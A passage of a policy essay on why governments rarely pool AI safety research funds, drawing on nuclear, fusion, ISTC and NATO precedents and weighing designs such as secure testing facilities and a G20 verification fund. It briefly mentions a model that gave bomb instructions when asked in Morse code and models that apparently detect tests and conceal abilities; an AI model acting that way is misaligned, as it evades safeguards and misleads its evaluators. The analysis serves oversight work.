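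The members also funded research in fields with obvious military uses. GAO warned that offensive and defensive research are especially hard to tell apart in biology, but biotechnology and the life sciences received more money than any other field, $192 million of the $697 million that the ISTC awarded from 1994 to 2005. The centre also supported joint experiments on how materials fail under shock, conducted by the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov and its American counterpart at Los Alamos. The governments evidently thought they could check individual projects well enough to work in these fields.

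Arms Control Wonk (2010) reported that President Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in August 2010 without giving a reason. According to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*, Russian officials had long worried that the centre exposed the country to military and commercial espionage. They also thought its work was finished, because most of the Soviet-era scientists had retired or died and Russia was spending more on research again. Russia had stayed despite the fear of spying while it needed the money. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, and the ISTC moved to Kazakhstan. It had funded more than $1.2 billion worth of proposals by the end of 2017, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*.

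Congressional investigators found that American money had helped Russian weapons institutes recruit younger scientists and keep important staff, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*. Governments that jointly fund AI safety could face the same problem if a grant lets a laboratory move its own money to capabilities research.

The ISTC's sister centre in Ukraine lost its largest funder for reasons that had little to do with secrecy. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the centre and 65 other organisations, including the UN's climate convention and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) gives the same reason for every withdrawal, that membership was contrary to American interests. The ISTC was not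 on the list.

The funders of the ISTC were mainly paying to keep scientists occupied. A mediocre three-year project on polluted soil still served that purpose if it kept a chemist from working for North Korea. An AI safety fund would need useful results, so its members would have to agree on who may use them. Recruiting the right people would also be harder. The ISTC paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day when the average Russian wage was about $4, whereas leading AI companies can pay far more than any public fund.

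### NATO's common budgets

NATO's members pay for some things together, using a formula based on national income. They agreed to spend €5.3 billion this way in 2026, including a military budget of €2.42 billion and a civil budget of €528.2 million (NATO, 2025). In July 2026 they raised the limit for 2027 to €6.5 billion and approved a €27 billion programme to modernise the alliance's fuel network (NATO, 2026). The decision required unanimity, and Turkey nearly delayed it. E&E News' *NATO seals €27B overhaul of Cold War-era fuel network* reports that Turkey dropped its objection at the last minute.

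NATO members pool far more money than anyone has proposed for an AI safety fund, and they do so for an openly military purpose, so a security framing does not stop governments from pooling. But NATO's common budgets amount to less than 1% of what the allies spend on defence. They pay for headquarters, communications, pipelines and other shared facilities, which give no member an advantage over the rest. The allies mostly keep weapons research in national programmes. Even in NATO's own scientific network, governments generally pay for their own researchers to take part, so the funding is coordinated rather than pooled.

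Two newer bodies work more directly on sensitive technology. One, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), helps companies develop products with both civilian and military uses. According to NATO DIANA, it received more than 3,600 proposals for its 2026 programme and chose 150 companies from 24 countries, and 15 of those companies later received another €300,000 each. The companies can use a network of test centres in universities and research institutes, which had to apply through their national defence ministries. Governments therefore share test centres, but each decides which of its own laboratories to open.

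The NATO Innovation Fund is a €1 billion venture capital fund for companies of this kind, with money from 24 of the 32 allies. The United States did not join when the others set it up. It may have seen no need to, since it has far more venture capital than the other allies. The other governments went ahead without the country that leads in the technology, which they have not done for AI safety. As with Pax Silica, though, they could hope for a profit.

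NATO allies also have practical reasons to pool resources that AI institutes lack. Armies that expect to fight together need compatible radios and fuel that works in all their vehicles. Institutes with separate budgets and incompatible tests lose time and money, but they can still do most of their work. NATO has also had common rules for handling secrets for decades, whereas the network of AI institutes includes countries, such as Kenya and Singapore, that have no military alliance with the other members.

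### Three conditions for sharing

The cases suggest that governments might be willing to share sensitive research if they can explain a safety device without revealing the weapon, if they trust one another, or if they expect the leading country to gain from the others' safety.

| Case | Could they share it without revealing a weapon? | Did they trust one another? | Did the leader gain from the others' safety? | What happened |
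|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1946 | No | Partly | Little | The United States ended the exchange |
| Britain, 1958 | No | Mostly | Yes, from a stronger ally | Exchange of designs, separate budgets |
| Simple PALs, Soviet Union | Yes | No | Yes | The United States shared the idea |
| Advanced PALs, China and Pakistan | Hardly | No | Yes | The United States refused |
| Magnetic fusion | Yes | No | Little, but it gained scientifically | Open research, joint machines decades later |
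| ISTC | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Joint funding, with each funder choosing its projects |
| NATO common funding | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Pooled budgets |

Trust between governments matters less than one might expect. Weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Yet it stopped sharing nuclear research with Britain in 1946, a year after they had won a war together. Trust matters more when partners have to reveal something dangerous, as the United States and Britain did under their 1958 agreement to exchange nuclear weapons information.

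A leading country's own benefit seems to be a reason to share safety technology, but not a sufficient one. The United States refused to give Pakistan better locks for its nuclear weapons, even though they would have made the United States safer. A country leading in AI would similarly benefit if careless developers abroad adopted its safety methods. That might persuade it to publish a general method, but probably not to explain one that depends on the details of its best model.

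The record of sharing between rivals best fits the view that governments share safety research when they can separate it from the weapon. This would explain why they treated simple PALs differently from advanced ones, and magnetic fusion differently from laser fusion, though they had other reasons in both cases. China and Pakistan also had weaker scientific ties with the United States than Russia did. Close allies do not strictly need this separation, since Britain and the United States exchanged the weapon designs themselves. For AI, this suggests that secrecy should block joint work with China on tests for biological weapons, for example, but not on protocols or published models, and that it should be a much smaller obstacle between Britain and Canada.

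All three conditions explain why governments shared research better than why they pooled money. The United States gave Britain its most dangerous knowledge without a common budget, and it gave the Soviet Union the idea of PALs for nothing. Governments pooled money when they had an additional reason. Russia could not pay its own scientists, NATO's armies needed the same pipelines, and the next fusion machine cost too much for most countries, as particle accelerators had when European governments founded CERN.

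Governments with enough reason to share costs can pool money for research even if they do not share the results. Under a 2010 treaty, Britain and France jointly paid for a laboratory at Valduc, in France, where each studies how the materials in its own nuclear warheads behave. They share the building and much of the equipment, but each keeps its experiments secret from the other. Governments that wanted a large computing cluster for AI safety could make a similar arrangement. If they wanted one enough to share the cost, anyone who attributes its absence to security concerns needs to explain why they have not done so.

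### The refusals that nobody recorded

Examples like these may give too hopeful a picture, because an agreement leaves a treaty, a budget and often an official history, while a refusal may leave only a memo in a closed archive. Many requests are never made because the scientists know they would be refused. GAO noticed the four Russian biological institutes that sent no proposals only because it knew from other work that they existed. Similarly, if an AI institute decides not to suggest a joint test because its security officials would object, outsiders will probably never hear about it.

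The objection is right that a handful of cases chosen for their different outcomes cannot show how often governments share sensitive research, and the true rate is probably lower than the table suggests. But one clear exception is enough to disprove the claim that security makes pooling impossible, and NATO and the ISTC are both exceptions. The comparisons within a single field are also less vulnerable to this bias, because they include known refusals. Historians would have to find many unrecorded cases in which the United States withheld simple, separable safety ideas from rivals to overturn the pattern Ding describes.

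Secrecy can hide cooperation between governments as well as refusals to cooperate. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that American officials had been secretly assisting the French nuclear weapons programme since the early 1970s. To stay within the law, they used what they called "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their plans and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. Neither government had wanted the public to know, since France prided itself on its independence and American law restricted such help. Today's AI institutes may have similar arrangements with one another or with intelligence agencies. If so, governments share more than their public statements suggest, though experts can advise one another in private without a common fund.

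## Whether safety research should stay national, and proposals for limited pooling

Supporters of national control over safety research argue that openness helps rivals and criminals, exposes intelligence and wastes a lead that a responsible country could use to make AI safe. If they are right, the lack of a common fund is not a problem, because such a fund could do harm.

### The case for national control

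Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve so fast that the country controlling them would gain a decisive military advantage. A rival could catch up by stealing a model's weights or the ideas behind its training. Aschenbrenner thought the leading American laboratories were badly protected against Chinese spies. He wanted the government to help secure the laboratories by vetting staff, isolating computers and dividing research so that few people knew all of it.

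Safety was part of his argument. If two countries are only a couple of months apart, neither has time to stop and repair a dangerous system, but a country that is a year or two ahead could use some of that lead to do so. He also noticed a free-rider problem in security. Precautions slow a company down, so each company skimps on them while its competitors do, although the country would be better off if they all accepted the delay.

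Aschenbrenner's argument for secrecy is mainly about knowledge of how to build powerful AI. It also applies to safety research that reveals such knowledge, as a paper on a new training method might, but not to a study of how often chatbots give bad medical advice.

American officials have made narrower claims, pointing to foreign military intelligence in June 2026 and to unrepaired American systems in September. Rebecca Hersman, who once ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that companies need to know what hostile states and terrorists are trying to do with AI, but that much of this information is too secret to share widely among their staff.

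### Slowing rivals and criminals

A delay is most useful when defenders can act during it. Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly increased the number of known weaknesses in some critical software by more than 1,000%. If attackers get such a model first, they can exploit the weaknesses before anyone repairs them. Keeping the model and its findings from most people for a few weeks is sensible, and it may be reasonable to keep them from some allies too.

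The delay gained by secrecy is unlikely to last long, and may be less than a year, because open-weight models soon catch up. Bengio and colleagues report that scientists broadly expect hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos to spread, in some cases through open models with poor safeguards.

Hiding a protective method also leaves other developers less safe. If an American laboratory finds a way to remove knowledge about weapons from a model and tells nobody, a developer in another country may release a model that still has that knowledge, and an attacker can then use that model against Americans. Bengio and colleagues say that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods that already existed. So publishing a method does not guarantee that others will adopt it, but they need to know about it before they can.

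Attackers read safety papers too, but that only justifies keeping some details from the public. Developers can still share those details with one another, as Anthropic planned to do with its approach to detecting dangerous nuclear conversations.

### Protecting intelligence

Realistic tests for biological or nuclear risks may depend on information from spies or intercepted messages. Publishing the tests could reveal what a government knows and how it found out. This is the best argument for secrecy, and it would hold even if every developer were trustworthy.

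But outsiders cannot check a secret test, and AI tests need a lot of checking. The first Singapore Consensus (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of the 2026 agenda, gives the example of a model that reliably explained how to build bombs if the user asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. Testers from outside a company have caught other problems in time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release.

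Secrecy can also keep information from the people who are supposed to have it. Hersman warns that a company that shares a finding about weapons may break export control law and face civil penalties or criminal charges. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to say nothing, even to people who could help.

Experts with security clearances can check one another's secret work. The two main American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have reviewed each other's designs for decades. AI has no comparable pool of reviewers yet. Hersman expects the group of people in AI companies with clearances to stay small and to include only American citizens, which excludes many of the people who know the models best.

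### A lead to spend on safety

Secrecy may lengthen a country's lead, but it can also slow the safety research that the country wants the lead for. Suppose a safety problem takes 10 months to solve with outside help, and the leading country is 8 months ahead of its rival if it works openly and 12 months ahead if it works in secret. Working openly, it completes 80% of the research before the rival catches up. If secrecy makes the research take 20% longer, the country needs 12 months and finishes just in time. If the research takes 60% longer, the country needs 16 months and completes only 75%, less than if it had worked openly.

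Secrecy therefore helps only if it lengthens the lead by a larger percentage than it lengthens the safety work. Nobody knows either percentage for AI. The leader would do best to keep its training methods secret and do the safety research openly, which would give it 12 months to do 10 months of safety work. That works to the extent that safety research can be separated from training methods.

The leading country also has to be willing to use its lead for safety work. A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) says that President Trump feared overregulation would hold America back in its race with China, so his June executive order set up only a voluntary 30-day review before companies release their most capable models. If the commentary is right, Trump was protecting the lead from safety checks, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted to use the lead to make time for them. A future president might act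 differently after a serious accident, but people deciding what to keep secret today can't count on that.

Working separately also duplicates effort. Some duplication is useful because a second team may find the first team's mistakes, but only if the teams compare their results, which secrecy prevents.

### Whether others would believe the results

If the American government tests a new model in secret and announces that it is safe, a foreign hospital or power company that wants to use the model has to trust the announcement. For this reason, Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect some uses in critical infrastructure to require checks by domestic firms. If every country insists on its own checks, developers will face many versions of the same test.

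Distrust matters more if governments want to limit dangerous development. Neither China nor the United States would accept the other's word that no company was training a forbidden model, and a secret method of checking would not help.

The United States cannot make itself safe by testing only American models. This is true even if, as supporters of national control may answer, being safe matters more than being believed and the United States has no plans for such an agreement. If a Chinese model could accidentally harm Americans, Americans benefit from knowing how to check it, and Chinese developers are unlikely to submit to a secret American method.

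Governments have a good case for withholding intelligence, details of unpatched software flaws, and techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities from AI models, but a poor case for withholding protective methods that other developers could adopt.

### Four designs for limited pooling

Several proposals try to protect the information that governments have good reason to guard while letting them cooperate on the rest. They fall into four designs, and governments could combine them:

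| Design | Security objection it answers | What it costs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund for less sensitive subjects | Safety research gives away capabilities or secrets | Leaves out some of the most dangerous risks | Why governments should pay |
| Club of allies with cleared staff | Joint research helps rivals | Clearances, secure buildings and few available experts | Accidents in countries outside the club |
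| Coordinated funding | Governments lose control of their research | Gaps and some duplication | Free-riding |
| Secure testing facilities | Outsiders could copy or leak a model | Specialised computers and engineering | What testers may do with their findings |

### A fund for less sensitive subjects

Governments could open a fund that pays only for research whose results every member is willing to see published. They could start choosing subjects from the Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss in April 2025. The Singapore Consensus uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research that developers would share widely out of self-interest. These areas include some verification methods, some standards and tests, and carefully defined thresholds for unacceptable risk.

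Even these areas contain sensitive work. Tegmark and colleagues think a country may want to warn others that a new system could help criminals everywhere, but may find techniques for making a system reveal more dangerous abilities too sensitive to share. A fund would therefore have to examine each project as well as its subject. It would need experts who could recognise sensitive work, some of whom might need clearances even though the research was public.

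The scientists met again in May 2026 and published an update to the consensus in July, but neither version comes with funding.

In September 2024, scientists from several countries met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the governance expert Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to pay for independent research. Its other two main proposals were that states should agree on how to prepare for emergencies and that developers should have to show that their most capable models are safe.

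The scientists wanted governments, philanthropists and companies to support the funds. The money would pay for basic safety research and for methods that let a state check a developer's test results without seeing private information. States might later use these methods to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The scientists thought researchers from several countries should jointly develop and try to break the methods, so that people everywhere could trust them.

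Verification is a good choice of subject because cooperating on it is fairly low-risk, even between rivals. The proposed size of the funds is harder to defend. The Venice scientists wanted them to grow to a "significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. Bengio and colleagues estimate that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. Much of that pays for data centres, but even 1% of the total would be several billion dollars, more than a hundred times what the British-led Alignment Project raised for its first round. Finance ministers would want control over money on that scale.

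Two years after the meeting, governments do not appear to have set up any of the Venice funds. The scientists had asked states to keep AI safety separate from their wider rivalry, but doing so has since become harder. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (July 2026) described the United States and China as moving further apart.

A low-sensitivity fund also gives governments no new reason to contribute, since anyone can read the results without paying. Some governments may also dislike the subject. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (equitablefutures, 2026) quotes Bengio as saying that the United States commented on drafts of that year's International AI Safety Report but declined to sign the final version. The report summarises scientific evidence for governments and reveals no military secrets, so secrecy is unlikely to explain the refusal. An American administration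 that will not sign a free report might not pay for research on the same risks.

Governments may find it easier to start by cooperating on a related subject that researchers can study without a security clearance, such as how AI affects jobs. Britain plans to open its AI Economics Institute to cooperation with other G7 countries, according to the UK government's *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. But this kind of research would do little to prevent a biological attack, and the same would be true of a fund that avoided every sensitive project.

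### A club of allies with cleared staff

Governments that trust one another could work together on subjects an open fund would have to avoid. They would admit only people with clearances and keep the results among themselves. The research would then be a club good, which would give members a reason to pay.

Hersman's proposal for an AI Threat Fusion Center shows how such work might operate inside one country. American intelligence agencies would tell selected AI company staff about real threats. The companies would report suspicious user behaviour, dangerous model answers and new model abilities, without handing over logs that identified ordinary users. Government and company experts would then test models together on classified computers, beginning with biological risks.

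The centre would share as much as it could with people without clearances. Analysts would write less secret versions of reports for wider use, a practice known as a "tear line", and officials would lower the classification of information as it became less sensitive. For the most secret subjects, an expert might get access to a single piece of information. To persuade companies to take part, Hersman wants rules that stop regulators and the police from using companies' reports to punish them.

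Hersman proposes that government and industry share staff and costs. She is more cautious about working with foreign governments because she thinks a fully joint centre would take too long to negotiate. She prefers a network in which the American centre works with existing bodies such as the British institute, and perhaps later with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Export controls would still be an obstacle. She also points out that the United States and Britain know far more about these threats than most other countries, and she expects the gap to grow because few foreigners have access to frontier models.

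The fusion centre was still only a proposal on 30 July, when Hersman and Wiley (2026) discussed it in the podcast *The Case for the Creation of an AI Threat Fusion Center*. Hersman had suggested that agencies include it among the partnerships with industry that Trump's June memorandum told them to build within 120 days. That period ended in early October, apparently with no such centre announced.

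As Hersman describes it, the centre would be an American institution with foreign connections, so it would not make up for the lack of a common fund. A joint budget could still pay for related unclassified work, such as software for handling test results. Smaller allies might contribute in return for warnings and guaranteed access to models.

Britain has considered partners outside the usual intelligence alliance. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These countries could act without waiting for the United States. They would have fewer frontier models to study, but they have strong universities, money and some influence over the supply of chips and equipment.

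Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million in philanthropic grants for work on what such countries could do, including testing models and serving as neutral inspectors of international agreements. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, and applications closed on 23 October 2026. The money is for researchers and organisers and does not commit any government to a joint budget.

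A club leaves out countries where accidents could start. If its members discover a safeguard and keep it secret, Chinese developers cannot use it. The club would need a rule for publishing protective methods once they no longer gave attackers much help. Governments could agree on the rule before starting work, since a country that had already made a discovery would have more reason to object.

### Separate budgets under common priorities

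Coordinated funding is the easiest design to start, because governments have already tried it for the synthetic content research that NIST announced in 2024. They could do the same for the priorities in the Singapore Consensus. One country might pay for research on open-weight models, another for better tests of AI agents and a third for tools that detect fake images.

This arrangement addresses a government's fear of losing control. The government can keep secret projects out of the programme, fund its own universities, and leave without taking anyone else's money. The arrangement also avoids a long argument about which country will host the fund.

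A programme of this kind still needs somebody to notice when two countries fund the same project or when nobody has chosen an important one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the British institute, an obvious candidate for this job, against becoming a research funder. They think its technical staff are its most valuable asset and should not do work that others can do. They would rather it planned ambitious research on verification with ARIA, the British agency for high-risk science. A small office could keep track of the programme, leaving the institutes' engineers free to test models.

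Governments that share priorities can still free-ride by endorsing the agenda and waiting for others to pay. NATO reduced this problem for shared facilities by fixing the percentage that each ally paid. Governments with coordinated programmes could do something similar without a common account if each promised to raise its own spending by an agreed amount whenever the others did. Parliaments would have to approve the money each year, so a partner might still break its promise.

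Separate budgets are also poorly suited to expensive equipment. If five governments each buy a fifth of a computing cluster, they will have five small clusters unless they connect them or put the machines in one place.

### Secure facilities for outside testers

Some valuable research requires access to an unreleased model, and its owner may reasonably refuse to send out a copy. A secure facility lets outsiders test the model without receiving one. The owner loads the model onto a protected computer, and the testers load their questions. The computer runs the test and releases only the kinds of results both sides have agreed on.

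Tegmark and colleagues describe the ideal version as double-blind, meaning that the testers cannot copy the model's parameters and the developer cannot see exactly which tests they run. This protects the developer's property and stops the developer from training the model to pass. A government could test the model with secret questions about biological weapons without showing them to the developer.

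The scientists in Singapore considered such facilities technically possible, but they had not settled how much access each kind of test required. A tester who only asks the model questions needs little access. Studying how the model works may require recording its internal activity, and checking whether a criminal could remove its safeguards may require retraining it. Each additional permission gives the tester another chance to learn how the model was built.

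Good isolation may also make the tests less realistic. Bengio and colleagues say that some recent models show signs of detecting when they are being tested and may conceal what they can do. Removing a model's usual tools and internet connection might make a test easier to detect.

Shared facilities for safety research would be a sensible use of pooled money. They are expensive, several institutes could use the same one, and governments would not have to show one another all their experiments. Britain and France already share a nuclear research laboratory on similar terms. The money could pay for the building, computers and software, while each government kept control of its own tests.

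Even with a secure building, governments would still have to decide what happens to the results. If French testers discover that an American model can break into a common type of router, both governments may want the testers to tell them before anyone else. The governments would then have to agree on who repairs the flaw, how long they keep it secret and whether the testers can publish a description.

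Export law can also stop foreign testers from using a well-engineered shared facility. Under the June export order, a British tester in an American facility would still have needed a licence, and Lawfare expects the government to face more sudden decisions about dangerous models. A treaty or standing licence for approved testers would make a shared facility a safer investment.

### Britain's plans for the G20

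Britain will soon have a chance to propose arrangements of this kind. In December 2026 it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The leaders' summit will be in Manchester in November 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had begun to promote the idea of a global AI agreement in September, presenting Britain as an "honest broker".

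Burnham gave more details on 30 November, after a letter from the AI Security Institute about the growing risks. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), he wants a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails. The first is that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. The second is that developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The fourth is that AI should serve good purposes, such as medicine, and be kept from people who would misuse it.

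Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the British institute, which was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. His announcement mentioned another £500 million from the British budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but it did not propose a common research fund.

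Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although some members of Parliament want stronger domestic oversight. Waiting for an agreement makes the outcome in Manchester more important for Britain, and it lets reluctant countries delay British legislation by negotiating slowly.

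The United States will be difficult to persuade. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that the White House would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. All G20 members, including China, then backed American principles that favour existing regulators and rules that target proven rather than hypothetical harms, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. Burnham mainly fears that AI will begin to improve itself beyond human control, which opponents could easily call hypothetical.

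A research fund might meet less resistance than a regulator. PYMNTS reports that the American proposal, known as the Carolina Principles, also encouraged governments to invest more in basic research. Britain could present a small fund for verification methods as an investment in basic research, with no power to inspect companies or set rules. Better tools for independent experts would make the third guardrail easier to put into practice.

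Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Britain is first seeking agreement on technical standards, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis. Starting with standards is reasonable, since they need little money and reveal few secrets. But the timetable is tight, and members of the British government disagree with one another.

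A verification fund could start without the United States and China, the two leading powers, although a global agreement on safety needs them both. France, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea, all G20 members, could begin with open-weight models and ordinary chips. If they published their methods and invited American and Chinese engineers to look for flaws, both powers could judge the results before deciding whether to join.
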